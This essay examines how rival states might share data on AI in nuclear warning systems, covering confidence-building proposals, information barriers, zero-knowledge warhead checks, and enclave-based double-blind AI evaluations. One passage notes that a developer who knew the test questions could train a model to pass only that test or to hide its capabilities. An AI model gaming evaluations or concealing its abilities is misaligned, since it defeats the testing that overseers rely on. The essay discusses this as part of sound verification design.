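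Even an exchange that nobody can fully check may improve safety. A country that learns how a rival's warning program failed can look for the same fault in its own. In the case of JDEC, Steinbruner noted that Americans also had a selfish reason to help Russia avoid false alarms, because a Russian false alarm endangered the United States.

### What people have proposed for nuclear AI

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, has the longest list of ideas. The researchers held a tabletop exercise and asked participants to propose confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps states take to reduce mistrust. The researchers then sorted the proposals into four groups: limits on AI in weapons, standards for safe use, better communication in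 a crisis, and education and knowledge-sharing.

Wehsener and colleagues order the options for each idea by how much effort and cooperation they require. On testing, for example, the easiest step is for an official to say that the United States will write internal standards for AI in nuclear weapon systems and follow them. As a middle step, countries could share their standards with allies and perhaps adversaries. The most demanding step is a multilateral agreement on standards, verified by inspections. Technical experts in the group thought countries could be open about how they test AI without revealing sensitive methods.

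The list also includes "joint data centers", with no description of the data they would hold. Its other suggestions include emergency teams for AI incidents, an international body to investigate cyberattacks on AI, and a norm against poisoning data that safety depends on.

Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), focus on steps that governments could take soon. They suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, perhaps between India and Pakistan, and declarations by each country of how it is bringing AI into its nuclear forces. Later, governments could share good practice on safety and agree on common performance standards. Countries that already cooperate on strategic matters could develop a common way to assess AI risks. Rivals could also tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising, without having to disclose data about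 their own systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, written with the Strategic Foresight Group, draws on a dialogue from 2022 to 2024 among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. It recommends that each country regularly audit the AI in its own command systems, and that the countries run joint research projects and simulation exercises. Technical-level officials would meet periodically, and senior leaders would meet at least once every two years. The audits would be voluntary, and rivals would learn nothing from them unless the government that conducted them chose to share the results.

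In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published policy options that include incident reports, technical briefings and joint red-teaming, mainly between the US government and AI companies, national laboratories and outside experts. US allies and partners would join exchanges on definitions and testing. For rivals, the options include meetings of officials and experts but no specific exchange of records.

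Rivals could also collaborate on some of the research on fail-safe protocols for AI that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended. The European Leadership Network has suggested starting instead with a halt to the riskiest uses until governments agree on a framework for assessing risk. It would combine the halt with official talks on human control and unofficial technical talks.

| Proposal | What rivals would exchange | Level of detail |
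|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues | Mostly statements and standards, but data too if they set up joint centres or inspections | Many options, with little on what data |
| Su and colleagues | Declarations, crisis messages and safety practices | Concrete first steps, few details of later ones |
| Future of Life Institute | Research and the results of joint exercises | General, with a timetable for meetings |
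| Federation of American Scientists | Mainly dialogue, since incident reports would circulate within the United States | Fairly specific on domestic channels |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Research findings | General |
| European Leadership Network | Dialogue | General |

Most of the proposals are for talks and statements. Statements are much easier to agree on, and people without access to classified systems can't easily judge which records a government could safely release. But none of the proposals is nearly as detailed as the JDEC memorandum, which specified the items in each report, the staff, the working languages and even the language of the signs.

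A proposal for sharing data could copy that format. A notice about a false alarm might give the month, the type of harmless event that triggered it, the kind of program involved, how far up the chain of command the alarm went, how long the error went unnoticed, and whether engineers had fixed the cause. It would leave out the sensor, its location and the exact reading. Governments could send the notice months later, since it would be meant to help others avoid the fault, not to calm a crisis. They would also have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report.

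### Who could act as a trusted third party

States can share information directly if they are willing to show it to a rival. For more sensitive records, they would need a trusted third party, a person or body that both sides allow to examine the records and report on them. No existing organisation is an obvious choice.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Legal protection for secrets | Acceptability to rivals |
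|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Strong in its own field, but little experience of nuclear AI | Fairly good, with confidentiality rules and immunity for staff | Moderate, because members may fear spies on the staff |
| Neutral state | Varies, and few have experts in both AI and nuclear command | Good if it passes a special law | Good as a host, weaker as a judge |
| National academies | Strong in AI and physics | Weak, because members remain subject to their own countries' laws | Good for talks, poor for secrets |
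| New joint body | As good as the experts the parties send | Whatever the parties negotiate | Good if they have equal control, but either can block it |

These ratings are judgements, and much would depend on the question. Among international agencies, the IAEA has the most experience of handling nuclear secrets, but in the recognised nuclear-weapon states it inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. Wehsener and colleagues give this as one reason they doubt the idea of creating an "IAEA" for AI computing power, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 workshop also thought the model might not fit. The test-ban organisation is used to receiving signed data from rival states, but its staff are experts on explosions and have no mandate to examine warning software.

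A neutral state could provide a building, visas and legal immunity, which would have solved some of JDEC's problems, but its guarantees would be less reliable. For decades many governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages.

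Scientists have sometimes cooperated across rival states before their governments did. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Academies could do similar groundwork on AI by agreeing on what counts as a false alarm, or by publishing a test that any country could run on its own system. But an academy that received a foreign rival's secrets could not lawfully withhold them from its own government if the law required disclosure.

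A small joint body with equal numbers of staff from each side would be the most promising choice for handling incident notices. It would not strictly be a third party, and it could not settle a dispute about whether a notice was true. If both governments wanted raw recordings inspected, they would probably have to choose the inspectors together for that one task, or use a technical method that gives an answer without showing anyone the data.

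### Pledges of human control and the talks of 2026

Governments have made more progress on principles than on data-sharing. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to maintain human control of nuclear weapons, in words similar to those in that year's American Nuclear Posture Review. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who used to lead the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the pledge does not mention AI.

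An early draft of the 2023 American-led declaration on military AI contained nearly the same words, but the final version dropped them and does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected because they worried that a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear use might make nuclear use seem legitimate when people order it.

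In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that the risks of military AI need careful consideration. Shanahan calls this an important beginning but notes that it is not binding, and he thinks formal agreements are unlikely soon. A pledge might slightly ease a rival's fear of automated launches, but it gives the rival nothing to check.

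Russia has made no equivalent joint statement with the United States. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He was describing the present technology more than making a promise about the future. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty treated human control as an implicit norm but had still made no formal joint declaration.

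In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. More than a hundred countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. In October 2026, India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its statement at least brought in a country that is left out of talks among the five nuclear-armed states the treaty recognizes.

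Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press nuclear-armed states. At a conference in December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their arsenals fully under human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu, adds that all nine boycotted the conference.

The older forums are working poorly. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states still hold consultations, which *Arms Control Today* covered in its November issue. In the same issue, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. Su and colleagues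 consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while relations are so poor, and would start in existing ones, including the international summits on responsible military AI.

The newest opportunity for data-sharing is between the United States and China. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is unclear whether either government would use the channel to report a fault in nuclear warning software. To do so, they would need to agree on what counts as an incident, who may read the reports and what the reports must omit. This would not require a new building, so they could avoid the arguments over tax and liability that held up the centre in Moscow.

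## Technical ways to answer a question without revealing the data

An inspector sometimes needs only a yes-or-no answer. Since the 1990s, nuclear laboratories have built machines that examine a secret object and show only that answer, and computer scientists have developed similar methods for software. In 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its AI models on secret questions, using a set-up meant to hide the model from the testers and the questions from Google. No government has announced a similar test of nuclear AI.

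### Information barriers

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only an agreed, non-secret result. The best-documented example comes from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. Both countries had plutonium from weapons they no longer needed, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that none of it went back into warheads. But the IAEA's usual instruments would have shown inspectors classified details.

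*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine that would test whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium has less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether its mass is above an agreed threshold. The first two tests would use gamma rays, and the third would use both gamma rays and neutrons. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), inspectors would see a green light for yes and a red one for no.

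The host country worried about leaks, so the design had no hard drives and kept secret readings only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone broke into the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power. Because inspectors worried that the host might rig the lights, an "open" mode let them measure non-secret plutonium and check the raw readings. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so a host could not easily rig it to work properly only during the checks.

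In the summer of 2000, American scientists demonstrated a version to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. They measured two non-secret plutonium samples in open mode and a real weapon component in secure mode. Then they let the Russians choose one of the non-secret samples to be measured again in secure mode.

Secrecy made the machines harder to repair. Langner and colleagues report that early prototypes had faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information. Inspectors also had to calibrate the equipment with non-secret plutonium, which might differ greatly from the secret items.

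Another problem was who should supply the machine. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA did, American and Russian officials would examine it using undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The experts agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly, but the initiative ended before anyone used it for real inspections. American and Russian scientists continued to test a prototype until 2010. Mayhew thinks they could have settled the remaining disputes with more time, and mainly blames a loss of political interest.

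In 2007 Britain and Norway began a joint project to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of another country's warhead. They developed a simple and fairly cheap information barrier and rehearsed an inspection, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host, Britain as the inspector, and radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. According to the UK government, the teams negotiated access in December 2008, and the inspectors monitored the dismantling of a single "notional" warhead in June 2009. The exercise tested the procedures without putting a real secret at risk, so it could not show whether Britain would let Norwegian inspectors near a real warhead.

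### Comparing two warheads without recording either

A plain lump of plutonium would pass all three of the Trilateral Initiative's tests, so passing them doesn't prove that a container holds a warhead. Inspectors could instead compare each item with a template, a warhead they have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. But a machine that stored the template's measurements would contain a record of a secret design.

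In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a comparison that never records the design. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The host works out how many neutrons from a beam should reach each detector behind a real warhead.
2. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that would bring its total to 1,000. A detector that should receive 300 neutrons starts at 700, and one that should receive 450 starts at 550.
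3. The beam passes through the item, and the detectors add the neutrons that arrive to their starting counts.
4. The inspectors read only the totals.

If the item matches the template, every detector shows about 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If the host has removed some heavy metal and 400 neutrons reach the first detector, it shows 1,100. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 either way, so 1,100 would stand out. The host also has to vary the starting counts at random, or the scatter in the totals would reveal how many neutrons came from the beam.

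A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for the template and one for the item, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes where. The choice makes no difference to an honest host, because the two sets should be equivalent. A set loaded to suit a fake would go behind the template half the time and show a mismatch. A cheating host would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting away with this ten times in a row.

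Computer scientists call such a method a zero-knowledge proof, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The 2014 results came from simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a working version that distinguished different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Its detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles, so they had no electronics that either side could rig. In 2018 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a gamma-ray method to tell mock warheads containing uranium from copies containing lead instead.

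None of these experiments used a real warhead. The method also fails if the template is a fake. It hides the design only when the items match, because a mismatch leaves a pattern in the totals.

### Methods for software

Software is harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They say there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. This is a strong objection to certifying a system as "safe" in general, but a weaker objection to a narrow claim, such as how many false alarms a program raised on a particular set of recordings, because anyone with the program and the recordings can repeat the count.

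Five methods could help to establish such claims, and they protect different things:

| Method | What stays hidden, and from whom | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | The model, from everyone except its owner | The mathematics, and that the owner really uses the committed model |
| Secure enclave | The model from the testers, the test cases from the model's owner, and both from the computer's operator | The chip maker, the approved code and the machine's physical security |
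| Encrypted computation | Each party's data, from the other parties | The mathematics, the software and the honesty of the inputs |
| Synthetic data | The real records, from researchers | That the artificial records copy what matters without giving away secrets |
| Differential privacy | Whether any single record affected a result, from readers of the result | Whoever adds the noise and counts the questions |

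A cryptographic commitment fixes which model is under test. The owner runs the model's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single number in the model would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the model from the string. The owner should mix in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise, a spy with a stolen file could hash it and compare the result with the published string to confirm that it was the model under test.

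A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data that the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how strangers can rely on one. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly what software it has loaded, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificates. A temporary key encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Both parties read the code in advance, check the attestation and only then send in their secrets. The operator could still cheat with the manufacturer's help, or if the chip or the agreed code had a flaw.

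Encrypted computation doesn't need a special chip. Suppose three radar sites had 3, 5 and 4 false alarms and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. They count on a dial from 0 to 99, on which 103 is the same as 3. The first site splits its 3 into the random pieces 40, 81 and 82, which add up to 203, or 3 on the dial. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The second site splits its 5 into 17, 60 and 28, the third splits its 4 into 91, 2 and 11, and they share their pieces in the same way. Each site then adds up its three pieces on the dial and announces the result. The results are 48, 43 and 21, which add up to 112, or 12 on the dial, the correct total. No site has seen another's number, although two sites working together could calculate the third's. The method also can't detect a site that lies about its own count.

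Related methods can handle AI models, but slowly. A model's owner can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the model, that the committed model gave a certain answer. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported such proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and each proof took up to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test cases would take more than three months on one machine. A warning classifier might be much smaller and faster to check. The owner usually sees the test cases in this kind of proof, however, so the testers would need new ones each time.

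Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble the real ones, and evaluators can use them to develop a test as well as to run one. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, describes how outside evaluators analysed training data that it did not want to publish. They learned the format from mock records, wrote their analysis and then had it run on the real data. A defence ministry could do the same with sensor recordings. Testing on artificial records alone would be less useful, because whoever makes them can include only the kinds of false alarm they already know about. Very realistic artificial records could also reveal how sensitive the real sensor is.

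Differential privacy means adding random noise to a result so that no single record can change it much. For any possible result, the rule is:

*Chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it*

The same limit applies with the two chances swapped. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.5, including a record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely.

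The rule was designed to protect individuals in statistics such as censuses, and it suits military secrets less well. It does not hide a system's overall false alarm rate, which may be what the ministry wants to keep secret. Hiding a whole sensor's contribution is also difficult because it requires so much noise. In the earlier example, six satellites had 12 false alarms between them, and one satellite caused nine. If any one satellite might cause up to ten, hiding its contribution at this level of privacy would take enough noise to typically change the total by about 14, making the published figure useless.

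### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

A company that sends its model to outside testers risks losing control of it, but if the testers send their questions to the company instead, the company could train the model on those questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to be safe only on that test, or to hide what it can do.

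*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a first trial in 2024 by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial used an enclave but involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took about 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computing.

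The second pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on 27 August 2026, reports that outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI, tested the model on unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content.

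For the AVERI test, Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI sent encrypted prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot shows that the arrangement can run, but not how safe the model is.

They also list several gaps. Google could not easily rebuild the model's software from public components, so the testers could not inspect all the code that handled their prompts, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the testers had to trust Google for part of that guarantee, because Google supplied the model, owned the computers and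 helped to verify them. This may be reasonable between a company and testers who want to work together, but two nuclear rivals would want much stronger proof.

A test of a nuclear warning program would also need to release less than AVERI's test, in which AVERI saw every answer the model gave. A list of the sensor readings that fooled the program would be very useful to an attacker. However, a warning classifier might be small enough to run on one chip. Larger models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak information.

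### A worked test of a warning classifier

Suppose a state wants to show that a new classifier for missile warnings rarely raises false alarms. The numbers here are invented. The test could go as follows:

1. The state publishes a commitment to the model, including its alarm threshold and the code that prepares the readings.
2. A third party that both sides accept publishes a commitment to a set of 10,000 harmless cases, so that it can't change them later.
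3. Both check the enclave's attestation and send in their secrets. The program inside stops if either file does not match its commitment.
4. The program runs all the cases and finds 12 false alarms. It releases only the agreed result and deletes everything else.

The model raised 12 false alarms in 10,000 cases, an estimated rate of 0.12 per cent. Another 10,000 cases of the same kind might easily have produced 8 or 17, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.21 per cent. The parties have agreed to publish "below 0.25 per cent" if the top of this interval is under that figure, which requires 15 or fewer false alarms. A model with a true rate of 0.25 per cent would raise 15 or fewer in about 2 per cent of such tests.

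Good models sometimes fail under this rule too. A model with a true rate of 0.12 per cent would raise 16 or more false alarms in about one test in six. The parties should therefore decide in advance whether they will publish a failure and whether the state may try again, since too many retries would eventually let a bad model pass.

A single pass reveals only that the number of false alarms was between 0 and 15. If the third party could keep asking about different thresholds, it could find the exact number in at most 14 yes-or-no questions. Letting it choose new cases for each question would be more dangerous. It could gradually map the model's weaknesses by submitting, for example, 10,000 readings from one satellite, then 10,000 with sunlight on high clouds. The agreement should therefore limit the number of questions and require each set of cases to cover a mixture of conditions.

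If the parties want to publish counts, adding noise helps hide individual readings. Suppose an attacker suspects that a certain reading fools the model, and has the program run the test once with that reading and once without it. Exact counts of 12 and 11 would confirm the suspicion. If the program adds noise with ε set to 0.5, each published count is within 6 of the true one about 95 per cent of the time, so the program might publish 10 and 13. An attacker who began with even odds could be at most 62 per cent sure after seeing the count that included the reading.

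If the program added new noise to each answer, an attacker could repeat the same questions a hundred times and average most of the noise away. Noise therefore protects the data only if the number of questions is limited. It also makes the results less precise, since a count of 12 might appear as 6 or 18. A larger dataset would solve this, because the same noise would hardly affect a count of 120 in 100,000 cases.

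### What a pass would leave open

This test also needs simulated attacks, a minimum share of which the model must detect, because otherwise a classifier that never raised an alarm would pass. Because detection rates are so sensitive, the parties might publish only that the model had passed both parts of the test and keep the required detection rate secret.

The commitment proves which file the enclave tested, but not that the warning centre runs the same file, a problem similar to that of the fake template warhead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of a model, its software and its standing instructions are approved, and provides attestation so that users can check which versions are running. A warning centre is unlikely to let outsiders connect to its computers, but a cleared reviewer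 could make unannounced visits and compare the installed file with the commitment.

The third party would also struggle to find realistic cases, since the best ones are in the state's secret archive. If the state chose the cases, it could leave out the hard ones. As a compromise, the state could commit to its whole archive, and the third party could pick record numbers at random without seeing the records. The third party could check that the archive had entries for publicly known space launches, but this would not reveal whether embarrassing events were missing. The records would also have to come from many separate events, not from repeated readings of a few launches.

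Even if the test is run honestly, a pass might not be very reassuring. Real attacks are so rare that, with a false-alarm rate just below 0.25 per cent, nearly all alarms could still be false. Showing that the rate is much lower would require testing many more harmless cases.

The hardware could be the weakest part, particularly if the machine were in the tested state's own building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered a key that Intel's enclaves use for attestation. With that key, a cheat could make an unprotected computer look like a secure one. Trask and colleagues now look too confident in saying that a cloud provider could not read an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory.

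Ordinary security reviews may not cover the hardware a service runs on. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing a private AI service run by Google, but did not review the platform of AMD chips underneath it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so Russia or China would also have to believe that the US government had not secretly obtained the companies' keys. Rivals could buy several identical machines, use one chosen at random and take another apart, but nobody can inspect every one of the billions of transistors in a modern chip. For warhead inspections, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around a simple processor from the 1970s, which is much easier to examine and which nobody at the time would have rigged to cheat an inspection. Such a chip might run a few hand-written rules, but not a modern neural network.

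Passing the test would not show how well the people and equipment around the model perform either. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began outside the software that judged sensor readings, and testing how officers respond to an alarm would require separate exercises.

The published bound probably gives an attacker little help, since nobody can tell from "below 0.25 per cent" which events fool the model. An attacker could learn more from a series of results. If a state's model passed a much stricter false alarm test after an update, a rival might guess that it now ignored fainter signals and try an attack that produced only faint signals. The state could reduce this risk by keeping the same published threshold every year.

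### How close this is to use in nuclear AI

The equipment closest to nuclear use dealt with plutonium, and the most advanced test of software involved a commercial chatbot model and partners on good terms. A test of a real warning classifier remains hypothetical. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives some grounds for optimism, finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and all grew out of weaker ones. Baker's main lesson was to develop methods that protect secrets, and a limited first system, before governments urgently need them. But Baker was considering rules on training large AI models with specialised chips, which leave more physical evidence than a small program in a warning centre.

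A government could first test the method domestically. One of its laboratories could hold an outdated warning program and recordings from retired sensors, while a university team wrote secret test cases in the same format. Cleared reviewers could then compare the enclave's answer with the full records to check whether the method gave the right result before anyone relied on it for a system in service.
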